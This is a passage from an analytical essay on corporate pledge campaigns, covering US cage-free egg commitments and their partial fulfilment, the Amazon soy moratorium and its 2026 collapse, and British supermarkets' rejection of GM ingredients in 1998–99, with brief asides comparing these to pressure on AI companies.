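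For larger companies the groups developed a routine. They chose a firm with a well-known brand that bought a lot of eggs, and asked for a private meeting. If talks failed, they made the dispute public and kept adding pressure until the company promised to change by a certain date. Then they praised it and went to its next competitor, which could no longer say that nobody else in the industry was doing this. (Some campaigners have since tried the same routine on AI companies.)

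In 2015, after talks with Costco failed, a coalition of groups organised protests, petitions and shareholder activism, bought newspaper advertisements and released undercover film from Costco's supply chain. Costco made its pledge that December. Most companies never faced a campaign like this, and many agreed after private talks. But every other grocer could see what had happened to Costco, so even a polite letter carried the threat of a similar campaign.

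The pressure on McDonald's built up more slowly. In 2011 Mercy for Animals released undercover film from Sparboe Farms, a McDonald's egg supplier. McDonald's dropped Sparboe but kept buying eggs from caged hens. The Humane Society of the United States continued to press the company in private. In early 2015 the large catering companies Sodexo, Aramark and Compass promised to stop using eggs from caged hens, including the liquid egg that kitchens buy in bulk. McDonald's could now expect producers to build cage-free barns for other large buyers too.

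McDonald's also had commercial reasons to act. Its American sales had been weak, a new chief executive wanted to improve the brand's image, and the company was about to start serving breakfast all day. The campaigners were therefore only partly responsible for its decision, though they had made caged hens an issue that a company trying to improve its image would consider.

### What better eggs cost

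McDonald's said in 2015 that its American restaurants used about 2 billion eggs a year. Bollard and Buckland, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder of cage-free campaigns, put the extra cost of producing cage-free eggs at 19 cents a dozen in 2025, or 1.6 cents an egg. At that rate, switching would cost McDonald's about $32 million a year, which is less than a tenth of 1 percent of its American restaurants' 2015 sales of roughly $36 billion.

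A campaign therefore didn't have to threaten much damage. If a third of every lost sale would have been profit for McDonald's or its franchisees, losing $96 million of sales, under 0.3 percent of the total, would have cost them as much as the better eggs. The company could reasonably concede without expecting a large boycott.

Egg producers had to spend money first. Industry analysts cited by Mendez and Peacock put the cost of converting to cage-free housing at $30 to $40 per hen, including some running costs. At about 300 eggs per hen a year, McDonald's needed nearly 7 million hens, which put the cost to its suppliers at $200 to $270 million. They could hope to recover it through higher prices. Franchisees run most McDonald's restaurants and pay for the food, so they and their customers bore much of the cost. As with Nike and its contractors, most of the cost of the company's promise fell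 on others.

Supermarkets had more to lose, because their customers buy eggs as a separate item and can see the price. According to an American study described in Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, 55 percent of consumers wouldn't pay extra for cage-free eggs, while the rest would pay at least $2.51 more per dozen. A shop that sells both kinds can therefore charge the second group much more. Bollard and Buckland found that the cheapest cage-free dozen at a Target in Chicago cost $4.69 and the cheapest caged dozen $2.99. In neighbouring Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99.

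These are a few prices from one moment, but they suggest that keeping its pledge costs a supermarket the wide margin on cage-free eggs, rather than 19 cents. The supermarket may also lose its thriftiest shoppers to a rival that still sells caged eggs. The Michigan law removes that risk because every shop has to follow it. Bollard and Buckland think shops could recover the margin by selling organic or pasture-raised eggs as the expensive option.

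Making a pledge in 2016 cost a supermarket almost nothing that year and ended the bad publicity at once. Most of the cost would come close to the deadline, and by then campaigners would have to threaten the company again. Unions had been able to take companies to arbitration under the Bangladesh Accord, but nobody could do that with the egg pledges because they were unilateral.

### Who kept their promises

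The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses data from producers to estimate how many hens live without cages. This count doesn't depend on restaurants or supermarkets reporting their progress, but it can't show who buys the eggs. Estimates of the cage-free share in 2015 range from 6 percent (Faunalytics) to about 13 percent (Bollard and Buckland). The share had reached 45 percent by May 2025 and about 48 percent a year later, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*. The USDA (2026) put the number of cage-free hens at 148.8 million in its monthly cage-free report of 1 July.

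That is a large change, but it falls well short of what companies promised. One researcher cited by Faunalytics estimated that 75 percent of American hens would need to be cage-free to meet the pledges due by 2025. The country had 308 million hens laying table eggs in February 2026, according to The Poultry Site's *US egg production up 2% in January* (2026), so the shortfall is around 80 million hens.

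Campaigners measure progress by counting companies rather than hens. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of animal groups, announced that, as of July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due by 2024 (Sarfas, 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). The figure covers 1,147 companies (Ethical Marketing News, 2025, *New Report*). Over 1,000 more pledges fell due in 2025, and including them lowers the share to 64 percent as of February 2026, according to data from the campaigners' tracker Chicken Watch, reported by Faunalytics. Together, these figures imply that companies had met only about a third of the pledges due in 2025.

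The 64 percent may be a little low. Campaigners treat a pledge as fulfilled when the company says so publicly, or when a supplier or an auditor confirms it, so a company that has fulfilled its pledge without announcing it can count as a failure. Many companies also don't publish their progress until around the middle of the following year. Bollard and Buckland's chart of European supermarkets is stricter, since it assigns a cage-free share of zero to companies that don't report.

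The count favors the companies in other ways too. A reader replying to Betts (2025) in *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* pointed out that the rate would overstate progress if the biggest egg buyers were the ones breaking their promises. The reader also noted that the 92 percent included companies that had met their commitments late.

Large American supermarkets broke their pledges. Walmart backed away first, saying that its customers and suppliers "have not kept pace with our aspiration", and Kroger and Target followed. Albertsons still published its progress but quietly removed its promise to reach 100 percent, as did the hotel chain Marriott. As of mid-2025, Subway insisted it would meet its deadline but hadn't reported progress for years. The manufacturers Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods removed their pledges without explanation, according to Sustainable Food Business'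 *US food manufacturers abandoning cage-free commitments*.

McDonald's met its pledge in the United States about two years early, and Starbucks has also met its pledge. The Humane League (2026), one of the main campaign groups, reports that Campbell's, PepsiCo and Hershey have met theirs. These companies use eggs as an ingredient, so few of their customers notice what the eggs cost. Costco and Amazon also kept their pledges, which shows that a large retailer can keep one, though Costco's customers pay a membership fee and are perhaps less likely to leave over the price of eggs.

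Even the laggards that Bollard and Buckland name, including Walmart, Kroger and Target, appear to have reached at least 25 percent cage-free eggs, enough to keep over 30 million hens out of cages. But Bollard and Buckland concede that state laws may be the main reason for this progress.

Supermarkets seem to lose little by breaking a pledge. In one survey, 46 percent of an American grocery chain's customers said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if the store broke a cage-free promise. But in another survey, 56 percent of egg buyers didn't know whether their store had made one. Faunalytics counts the campaign against Ahold Delhaize, which owns several American supermarket chains, as a success because the company recommitted to going cage-free by 2032. Bollard and Buckland report that the company had itself postponed its 2025 deadline by seven years in December 2024. If both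 reports refer to the same new deadline, the campaign may have made the promise firmer, but it didn't shorten the delay.

### What the law did

Producers moved some of the hens out of cages because voters and legislators required it. California's Proposition 2 of 2008 required that hens be able to turn around and extend their limbs, but its vague wording let producers switch to larger cages. Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018, banned cages outright and also applied to eggs from other states. Massachusetts, Washington, Oregon, Michigan and others also banned the sale of caged eggs, and by mid-2025 seven states barred supermarkets from selling them.

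About 23 percent of Americans live in those seven states. If they eat an average number of eggs, and all of those eggs are cage-free, the laws account for 23 points of the national share of 48 percent. Another 6 to 13 points come from consumers who were already choosing cage-free eggs in 2015. That leaves roughly 12 to 19 points for company pledges and any later growth in demand. This rough estimate overstates the effect of the laws if they don't cover some of the eggs in processed food. It also subtracts some eggs twice, because many of the people who were already buying cage-free eggs in 2015 lived in those states.

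The egg and meat industries have tried to overturn these laws. Pork producers argued that Proposition 12, which also sets rules for pigs, unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, but the Supreme Court rejected their case in 2023. In July 2025 the federal government sued California, arguing that federal law on egg inspection overrides the state's rules. The agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, has urged Congress to abolish state bans on selling eggs from caged hens.

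Politicians can also postpone a deadline. Nevada's governor suspended the state's ban for 120 days in 2025, and Arizona's governor delayed her state's by seven years. But undoing a law takes an official decision that opponents can contest, while a company can drop its pledge by editing a web page.

Laws seem to matter most where customers pay the least attention to which eggs a company uses. Guests rarely consider eggs when choosing a hotel, and a study summarised in Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* found that regulation was the main reason hotels switched to cage-free eggs.

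### Bird flu and the price of eggs

Several companies blamed bird flu for missing their deadlines. American egg farms lost 151.2 million hens to the disease between February 2022 and April 2026, according to The Poultry Site's *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses* (2026). Eggs became scarce and expensive, so supermarkets had an obvious reason to keep selling the cheapest ones.

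Bird flu is a weak explanation for a decade of slow progress. Bollard and Buckland say that US Foods and Chick-fil-A, which both cited bird flu, had done little before it arrived, and that the supply of caged eggs has since fallen by more than the supply of cage-free eggs. In a survey of large egg producers published in January 2025, nearly all expected no shortages of cage-free eggs, or only brief ones, in the next two years.

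The shortage has also ended. Eggs cost an average of $2.25 a dozen in April 2026, 62 percent less than a year earlier. The number of cage-free hens grew by 16 percent in the year to March 2026, according to Agri-Pulse's *Egg prices avoid past spikes with fewer HPAI cases* (2026). Yet Chick-fil-A, still citing bird flu, has warned that it may miss its end-of-2026 deadline, as Fox News' *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge* reports.

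Low prices for caged eggs make the pledges harder to keep, as they did after the bird flu outbreak of 2014 and 2015. The outbreak had made caged eggs nearly as expensive as cage-free ones, so switching looked cheap. But 229 food companies pledged "just as egg prices went into freefall," according to Trevor Amen, an economist at the agricultural lender CoBank (Poultry Times' *Cage-free egg pledges yielding to market reality*).

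### How much the campaigns changed

Mendez and Peacock made the most careful attempt to isolate the effect of pledges. Using data from 44 countries from 2006 to 2018, they tested whether a country's cage-free share rose as companies there made more pledges, controlling for laws, bird flu and lasting differences between countries. Each extra pledge was associated with an average rise of 0.035 percentage points in the cage-free share, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.06. At that rate, Canada's 16 pledges in 2017 would move about 147,000 hens out of cages.

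American companies had made around 400 pledges by 2018. If each had the average effect, together they raised the cage-free share by about 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 4 to 24. Mendez and Peacock summarise an earlier model of the American market, in which pledges raised the share by between 2.1 and 10 points over a similar period.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The study gives a café chain's pledge the same weight as Walmart's, because data on how many eggs each company buys are rarely available. Growing enthusiasm for animal welfare could also have led to both the pledges and the cage-free barns. Mendez and Peacock tested whether more cage-free barns encouraged pledges and found no sign that they did. They are moderately confident in their result. Their data end before most of the deadlines, so the study can't show what happens when large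 companies back out.

The same study found no statistically significant effect of legislation, but this doesn't show that laws are ineffective, because the study grouped full bans on cages with European rules that still allow larger cages, and its data ended before Proposition 12 took effect.

Estimates of how many hens each dollar of campaigning helps depend heavily on what would have happened without the campaigns. Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* covers campaigns up to 2018 for both laying hens and chickens raised for meat. The Humane League's estimate, in *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns*, is about two hens per dollar. The group counts hens rather than years of life, so its lower figure isn't necessarily more conservative. It also assumes that without activists hens would have had a "near-zero chance"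 of leaving their cages, which is hard to accept for the United States, where many shoppers willingly pay more for cage-free eggs. The group chose not to publish the underlying data, so outsiders can't check how much this assumption affects the estimate.

Some critics doubt that cage-free hens are better off, because these hens have sometimes had higher injury rates than caged ones. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens’ welfare?* cites research linking the injuries to farmers' inexperience with the new barns, so injury rates should fall as farmers gain practice. It concludes that the campaigns probably help hens if companies keep their promises.

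## The Amazon soy moratorium, 2006 to 2026

In July 2006, traders responsible for about 90 percent of the Brazilian Amazon's soy jointly agreed to stop buying beans grown on newly cleared land. Food companies, by contrast, made their egg pledges separately, so a supermarket that kept its promise could lose shoppers to one that didn't. The traders' agreement, the Amazon soy moratorium, lasted more than 19 years. The biggest traders left it in January 2026, days after Brazil's largest soy-producing state began withdrawing tax breaks from companies that took part.

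### How the campaign reached the traders

Soy fields in the Amazon expanded by a million hectares between 2001 and 2006, and some of them directly replaced rainforest. Three American companies, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, were among the main buyers. Shoppers had little way of punishing these traders, which sell mostly to other companies.

In the spring of 2006 Greenpeace published a report that linked the three traders to millions of hectares of deforestation and called on them to leave the region. Much exported soy becomes animal feed, and Greenpeace traced some of it to chicken that McDonald's sold in Europe. McDonald's and several European retailers then pushed for a change. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows Brazil's Soy Moratorium still needed to preserve Amazon* (2015) explains that this put pressure on traders such as Cargill. The Rainforest Action Network had pressured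 Boise Cascade through its customers in much the same way.

By July two trade associations, Abiove for vegetable oil producers and Anec for grain exporters, had announced a two-year ban. They renewed it every year or two until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely.

### How the ban worked

The traders promised not to buy or finance soy grown on Amazon land cleared after 24 July 2006. They later moved the date to 22 July 2008, to match a cut-off in the Forest Code, the national law on clearing private land. The change exempted land cleared in the intervening two years, and a rule like this deters less clearing if landowners expect the date to move again.

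A joint Soy Working Group of traders, environmental groups and government agencies ran the system. Each year it commissioned satellite maps of soy fields and compared them with the government's deforestation maps. According to Rausch, in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*, the group looked for soy on clearings larger than 25 hectares in municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy, which contained 98 percent of the soy area in the 2018/19 season.

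The working group then identified who owned each offending field, using farm visits and the Rural Environmental Registry, a government database of property boundaries. Each year it gave the traders a list of farms that had broken the rule. The traders had to stop buying from those farms, and independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists annually, as AP's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land* describes.

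The traders refused all soy from a listed farm, including beans from its older fields. But a farmer could clear forest for cattle without being listed, as long as he grew no soy on that land. *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) found at least 627 soy farms in the state of Mato Grosso that had cleared forest illegally since the moratorium began, while the traders had excluded only 115.

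The ban also affected people who had never grown soy. Ranchers and speculators often clear forest hoping to sell the land to a soy farmer later. Under the moratorium, farmers could never sell the main traders soy grown on land cleared after the cut-off date, so that land was worth less. The Forest Code is less strict, because owners can sometimes make up for illegal clearing afterwards.

### Why refusing together cost less

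If a single trader refuses a farmer's soybeans because they come from newly cleared land, the farmer sells them to a rival, so the trader loses the business and the forest is gone anyway. If nearly every trader refuses, the farmer has hardly any buyers and is better off planting on old pasture. The traders can then buy about as much soy as before without losing supplies to one another.

The moratorium worked because the Amazon had plenty of old pasture. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 9.7 to 15 million hectares of land cleared before the 2008 cut-off were available for soy. Soy production in the Amazon rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the UCSB Bren School. If forest had been the only land left for new soy, companies would have had to give up growth to keep the same promise.

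Monitoring was also cheaper because the working group made one set of maps for everyone, whereas a trader acting alone would have needed its own system for tracing beans to farms. It also helped that farmers couldn't easily ignore the large traders, which were few and lent farmers money as well as buying their crops.

Joining the moratorium doesn't seem to have hurt the traders' business. In an earlier manuscript of *The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, Rausch and colleagues counted the companies buying soy in each Amazon municipality from 2004 to 2022. The number of participating companies rose, while the number of non-participants hardly changed. The researchers suggest that membership helped traders sell to customers with stricter environmental standards. Large exporters might have expanded in the Amazon anyway, so this doesn't prove that the moratorium was profitable, but it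 gives no sign that traders sacrificed profit.

### How much forest it saved

Gibbs and colleagues used satellite data to see what new soy fields had replaced. In the two years before the agreement, nearly 30 percent of soy expansion in the Amazon came from clearing forest. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 1 percent, although soy had spread over another 1.3 million hectares. In the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna region that the moratorium didn't cover, between 11 and 23 percent of each year's expansion from 2007 to 2013 still replaced native vegetation.

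These figures show that farmers largely obeyed the rule, but not how much forest it saved. A farmer might have planted soy on a pasture and cleared forest for the cattle. The federal government was also creating reserves, raising penalties and restricting credit to landowners who broke forest rules. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84 percent between 2004 and 2012, and the decline began two years before the traders acted.

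*Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) uses triple differences to separate the moratorium's effect from other influences. This method adds a second comparison to the difference-in-differences method that Harrison and Scorse applied to Indonesian wages. After 2006, the yearly rate of clearing fell by 0.98 percentage points more on Amazon land suitable for soy than on unsuitable land, where government policies applied but the moratorium should have mattered less.

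Something that affected soy everywhere, such as a fall in its price, could have produced that gap. Heilmayr and colleagues therefore made the same comparison in the Cerrado, where clearing also fell more on soy-suitable land, by 0.42 points. The moratorium can't explain that difference, so only the rest of the Amazon gap, about 0.56 points, might be due to the moratorium. The full model, which also adjusts for other differences between places, gives an estimate of 0.66 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.98.

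On this estimate, the moratorium reduced deforestation by 35 percent between 2006 and 2016 on the soy-suitable land studied, saving 1.8 million (±0.9 million) hectares of forest. It accounted for only a quarter of the total fall in the rate of clearing on that land between 2002 and 2016, so most of the fall had other causes.

The moratorium depended heavily on the government's data. In Mato Grosso, Heilmayr and colleagues found the largest effect, 1.53 points, where the working group monitored soy and owners had registered their land. They found no significant effect where neither was true. Registration had no measurable effect outside the moratorium. Landowners seem to have responded when someone could both identify them and refuse their crop.

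Farmers may have moved some of their clearing to the Cerrado, which would reduce the moratorium's real benefit. It would also exaggerate the measured effect, because the Cerrado is the comparison region. The 2020 study found little sign of this shift, though according to the 2026 article some of the pressure may have moved there. *Deforestation-focused policies do not reduce degradation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Cammelli, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) found that policies like the moratorium also fail to prevent damage that thins a forest without removing it, such as damage from fire or logging.

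The traders kept to the rule even when President Jair Bolsonaro weakened environmental protection between 2019 and 2022. According to the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG, 2026), only 4 percent of the 6 million hectares of soy added through 2024 replaced forest, and the share stayed low during Bolsonaro's presidency.

### What the growers objected to

The Forest Code lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20 percent of their property. The moratorium made no exception for legal clearing, so a farmer could obey the law and still lose most potential buyers. The growers' association Aprosoja called this a private restriction without compensation and said small and medium-sized farmers suffered most (Bouças 2026, *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*). Lucas Beber, who leads the association in Mato Grosso, told AP that the moratorium served European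 customers, who now take less than 14 percent of Brazil's soy exports.

The moratorium was a real restriction, but most soy farmers had little to gain from ending it. Rausch and colleagues found 739,000 hectares of soy-suitable land that owners had cleared legally after the cut-off date, but only about 20,000 hectares were on farms that grew soy. Soy farms also contained 60,000 hectares of forest that their owners could still legally clear, equal to less than 1 percent of the area planted with soy in the Amazon.

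Other landowners had much more at stake. Private properties contain 9.1 million hectares of soy-suitable forest that their owners could legally clear under the Forest Code. According to the manuscript, almost 32,000 properties have such land, and only 155 of them grow soy. The owners could sell the land for more if the main traders would buy soy grown on it. This financial interest is real, but it differs from the hardship among working soy farmers that the growers' association describes.

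Growers also suspected that traders used the moratorium to pay them less. Rausch and colleagues compared average prices in municipalities on either side of the boundary between the Amazon and the Cerrado and found no systematic difference. Tiago Reis, a co-author, told Bouças that this disproved both the accusation of a cartel and the claim that farmers had lost money. His second conclusion goes too far. As he and his co-authors acknowledge in the manuscript, a municipal average can't show what excluded farmers received, and higher prices for others could have offset lower prices for them.

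### A cartel case and a tax law

Competition law prohibits rivals from agreeing on prices and can also prohibit them from jointly refusing to deal with a supplier. The moratorium worked because rival traders jointly refused to buy from certain farms. A trader that rejected the same farms on its own would have faced much less legal risk, but it would also have protected far less forest.

Growers and congressional committees took this argument to CADE, Brazil's competition authority. They described the moratorium as a collective boycott that imposed stricter conditions than the law. In August 2025 CADE's investigators opened a case against Abiove, Anec and about 30 companies. They also ordered the moratorium suspended and set a fine of 250,000 reais (about $46,000) for each day of disobedience, according to the law firm Lefosse's *Soy Moratorium* (2026). A federal court blocked the order within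 days, and in November the Supreme Court judge Flávio Dino froze the entire case.

By January 2026 the traders were therefore free to continue the moratorium, but Mato Grosso had made doing so expensive. A 2024 state law denied tax incentives and public land to companies in agreements that restrict farming more than environmental legislation does. Dino had suspended the law for a time, but it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Estado de Minas' *Agro vê pá de cal na Moratória da Soja* (2026), companies had to choose between the moratorium and their tax benefits.

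Estimates of the money involved differ widely. Beber told AP that participating companies received about 4 billion reais a year, or $743.5 million. State auditors' preliminary figure was 4.7 billion reais for the whole period from 2019 to 2024, including roughly 1.5 billion each for ADM and Bunge, according to Exame's *Moratória da soja entra em nova fase em 2026* (2026). Even on the auditors' lower figure, staying in the moratorium would have cost ADM around 250 million reais a year, or about $46 million.

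Like the gun owners' boycott of Smith & Wesson, this loss was a punishment for conceding (p in the earlier inequality). But Mato Grosso's legislators imposed it through the tax system, so no trader could avoid it by persuading rivals to join the moratorium.

On 5 January the state's governor announced that Abiove and major traders were leaving. Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of the companies had already disappeared from the moratorium's website, and named the tax change as a key factor. Abiove said that individual companies could stay if they gave up the tax breaks. By July the website listed no companies, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). Once the largest traders had gone, a company that stayed would have paid more tax while its rivals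 bought the soy it refused.

The cartel case may also have contributed to the traders' exit. A source at CADE told Estado de Minas that a formal exit could influence any penalty or make a settlement easier. A separate lawsuit in Mato Grosso was seeking more than 1 billion reais in damages. But the traders stayed through the first months of the cartel investigation and left when the tax law took effect, so the tax law was probably decisive.

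Their departure is good evidence that they had taken part because it served their commercial interests. For 19 years the moratorium protected their reputation and their access to European markets at little cost, and they kept it going even when the federal government lost interest in protecting the forest. They left when staying began to cost a large company tens of millions of dollars a year. Abiove said each company would continue to meet its customers' demands individually. Most still have public commitments to reduce deforestation, but each company sets its own.

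### Deforestation after the traders left

Rausch and colleagues forecast that ending the moratorium will destroy an extra 1.4 million hectares of forest by 2035, with a margin of error of 0.67 million. In their manuscript, they start with about 23.6 million hectares of remaining vegetation on land suitable for soy, which landowners had been clearing at roughly 0.6 percent a year. From 2026, they add 0.66 percentage points to that rate, the reduction that the 2020 study attributed to the moratorium. This roughly doubles the rate of clearing and raises the expected loss by 2035 from 1.6 million to 3.0 million hectares.

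The forecast therefore assumes that ending the agreement will do as much harm as starting it did good. That could be too pessimistic if companies keep their individual promises or the government enforces the Forest Code better. It could also be too optimistic, since the forecast leaves out the region's growing biofuel industry. Aprosoja objects that the forecast includes illegal clearing even though the law hasn't been relaxed. But landowners have cleared land illegally before. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) cites a study that found 91 percent of Amazon deforestation in the year to July 2024 was illegal.

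Two of the six authors work for organisations that campaigned for the moratorium, Reis at WWF-Brazil and Cristiane Mazzetti at Greenpeace Brazil. Both groups belonged to the Soy Working Group and took part in the Supreme Court case, and WWF-Switzerland helped to fund the research. The authors have published their data and code, so other people can check the results. The article's figures of 35 percent and 1.8 million hectares are not new evidence, because they come from the 2020 study, whose four authors all worked at universities. (Two of them, Lisa Rausch and Holly Gibbs, also wrote the new article.)

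So far, deforestation has fallen. Brazil's space agency recorded 1,295 square kilometres of clearing in the Amazon in the first half of 2026, 38 percent less than a year earlier, according to Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation falls to 10-year low in first half of 2026* (2026). The agency's satellite alerts for the 12 months to July covered 2,874 square kilometres, the lowest total since 2012/13, Human Progress reports. The growers told the Supreme Court that this contradicted "alarmist" predictions.

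Half a year is too short to show how the traders' departure affected clearing. Landowners need time to respond to a new market for their land, and clearing might have fallen even further if the traders had stayed. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government has also been trying to end deforestation, so federal enforcement may explain more of the fall than anything the traders did.

Still, the growers have a point that the forecast may be too high. The manuscript's calculation implies about 3,000 square kilometres of clearing in 2026 on soy-suitable land alone, more than the alerts covered across the whole Brazilian Amazon in the year to July. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because alerts miss some clearing and the forecast includes some vegetation that isn't forest. But the forecast starts from the average for 2014 to 2024, which includes the Bolsonaro years. If enforcement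 stays as strong as it is now, the extra loss could be well below 1.4 million hectares. A future government could weaken enforcement again, and the traders' rule would no longer limit the damage.

### A legal victory that came too late

On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on both the tax laws and the moratorium. It upheld the laws of Mato Grosso and Rondônia, reasoning that states may set conditions for tax benefits. Only the court's president, Edson Fachin, dissented on this point. According to TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*, he argued that states can't use taxes to punish companies for protecting the environment more than they have to.

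The court also found the moratorium lawful. Dino called it a legitimate use of companies' freedom to choose their suppliers, and five other judges agreed, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*. Three judges thought CADE should decide, and one of them, Dias Toffoli, said he considered the pact a cartel. The court ordered CADE to drop its case, and CADE did so in September without ruling on the substance. On 7 October CADE rejected a last appeal by the Mato Grosso growers, fined them 250,000 reais for trying to delay the proceedings and closed the case for good.

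By the time the traders won the right to the agreement, they had already abandoned it. Abiove welcomed the ruling but, AP noted, spoke of the moratorium in the past tense. The growers promised to fight any attempt to recreate it.

The cartel accusation therefore failed, but it first exposed the companies to a year of legal risk. *Reviver a Moratória da Soja* (de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026) argues that CADE's action gave companies the impression that protecting the environment is the state's job alone. The ruling rests on Brazil's constitution, and CADE never decided whether the moratorium harmed competition. So companies elsewhere that want to restrain themselves jointly, including AI developers that have proposed coordinating their pace, can't assume their own authorities would reach the same result.

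Rausch and colleagues suggest a replacement that would be easier to defend. A 2023 decree allows Brazil's environment ministry to publish a list of properties with no deforestation since 2008. Each trader could consult the list and decide for itself, so rivals wouldn't need to agree on whom to exclude. But a trader could also ignore the list and buy the soy that others refused, unless customers in Europe and China insisted that traders follow it.

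A public list also wouldn't solve the tax problem. Tocantins and Maranhão have passed laws similar to those in Mato Grosso and Rondônia, and Pará and Goiás are considering them. A binding agreement might have made it harder for traders to leave in January, but it wouldn't have restored their tax breaks. The federal government had backed the moratorium for years but could not protect it from a state government that opposed it.

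Foreign pressure may eventually make such laws less attractive. In June 2026 the United States cited Mato Grosso's law among its reasons for deciding to impose a 25 percent tariff on Brazil, arguing that the law removed companies' incentives to limit deforestation and gave Brazil an unfair trade advantage.

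## Supermarkets and genetically modified food in Europe

Several years before European retailers helped push the soy traders into the 2006 Amazon moratorium, they had rejected soybeans that were genetically modified (GM). A GM crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered directly, often by adding a gene from another species. In 1998 and 1999, nearly every large British supermarket chain, and many on the continent, stopped using GM ingredients in own-label food. The companies that developed GM crops never accepted that the crops were dangerous, but campaigners shut the crops out of most of the European food market by putting pressure on supermarkets.

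### Soybeans that shoppers hadn't chosen

In 1996 American farmers began planting Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybean, which survives the company's weedkiller Roundup, so a farmer could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. The first harvest reached Europe that autumn, mixed with ordinary beans. Soy goes into many processed foods, so people had no practical way to avoid the modified beans.

The mad cow crisis came at a bad time for Monsanto. In March 1996 British ministers, who had insisted for years that beef was safe, announced that the cattle disease, BSE, was probably linked to a fatal brain disease in humans. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but the reversal made official reassurances about food much harder to believe. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach Us* (Mohorčich 2018) cites surveys in which opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and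 from 51 to 81 percent in Greece between 1996 and 1999.

Shoppers had not always objected to GM food. Sainsbury's and Safeway sold purée made from GM tomatoes in clearly labelled cans for about 18 percent less than ordinary purée, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. In the summer of 1996, the GM purée outsold its competitors. Shoppers could choose the purée and save money by buying it, but the soybeans gave them no choice and no obvious saving.

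### One frozen-food chain, then nearly everyone

In March 1998, the British frozen-food chain Iceland promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-label food by May. Many in the industry said nobody could guarantee that imported soy was unmodified. Iceland found suppliers, mainly in the United States, that would keep unmodified soybeans separate from modified ones, according to Farmers Weekly's *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998).

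Iceland's founder, Malcolm Walker, describes the supermarket's GM policy as his own decision. In *We really were Doing It Right on GM food*, Walker (2019) says he was offended that people would have to eat GM food whether they liked it or not. He denies acting for commercial gain but adds that the policy boosted sales, so although he may well have been willing to lose money over it, he didn't have to.

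Most of Walker's rivals took about a year to follow him, though he also remembers them following "very quickly". The Independent reported in 1999 that the few people who noticed his announcement had greeted it with derision. Meanwhile Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets about supermarkets that used GM ingredients, and press coverage grew. Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's made their promises within a day of each other in March 1999. Tesco, the market leader, gave in that April, as did Unilever, the world's largest food manufacturer. According to Walker, the caterers at Monsanto's British offices also stopped serving GM food.

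### Why the shops gave way

Tesco had little to lose by removing genetically modified ingredients. Waugh (1999) reported in *Tesco and Unilever ban GM products banned* that only about 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products contained modified soy or maize, and a Tesco director said customers saw no new benefit in them. Modified soybeans saved farmers money on weeding, but supermarkets couldn't use that as a selling point with shoppers.

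Refusing looked riskier because by April Tesco was the only big chain that hadn't responded to the public's concern, and worried shoppers could easily go to another supermarket. Unlike American grocers, who later faced a similar choice over eggs, Tesco didn't have to fear losing thrifty customers if it changed, because soy is such a small part of a ready meal that the price hardly moves.

Campaigners and competitors also made it easier for supermarkets to drop modified ingredients. Greenpeace joined a task force with Tesco to find unmodified ones. Sainsbury's formed a buying group with Marks & Spencer, Carrefour of France, Migros of Switzerland and others (Fallon, 1999, *Sainsbury Forms Group to Eliminate GM Ingredients*). Farmers and processors had more reason to keep unmodified beans separate for seven chains than for one.

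*Targeting capital*, by the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro (2009), compares the British campaign, which effectively closed the market to genetically modified food, with a similar American one that had a negligible impact. They attribute much of the difference to the commodity chain, the series of companies between the seed and the shopper. Britain had a few large supermarket chains that competed fiercely, often over the quality of their food. Their later book describes supermarkets as "both very powerful and very vulnerable". In the United States, the companies that handled and processed crops were more concentrated than the retailers, so a worried retailer had less influence over its suppliers.

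This explanation fits what happened next. In late 1999 British chains also began to promise meat from animals that hadn't eaten GM feed. Greenpeace's *UK supermarkets move out of GM-fed animal products* (1999) called it "a decisive blow to the biotechnology industry". But animals eat far more soy than people do, and unmodified feed became expensive. Most retailers, including Walker's company, eventually allowed GM feed again. Walker says scientists had assured them that the feed didn't affect the meat. European law doesn't require a label on meat from animals raised on GM feed, so few shoppers would have noticed. The shops dropped this promise when it became expensive but kept their earlier one, which cost them little, and this suggests that they weren't sacrificing profit.

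### What it did to Monsanto

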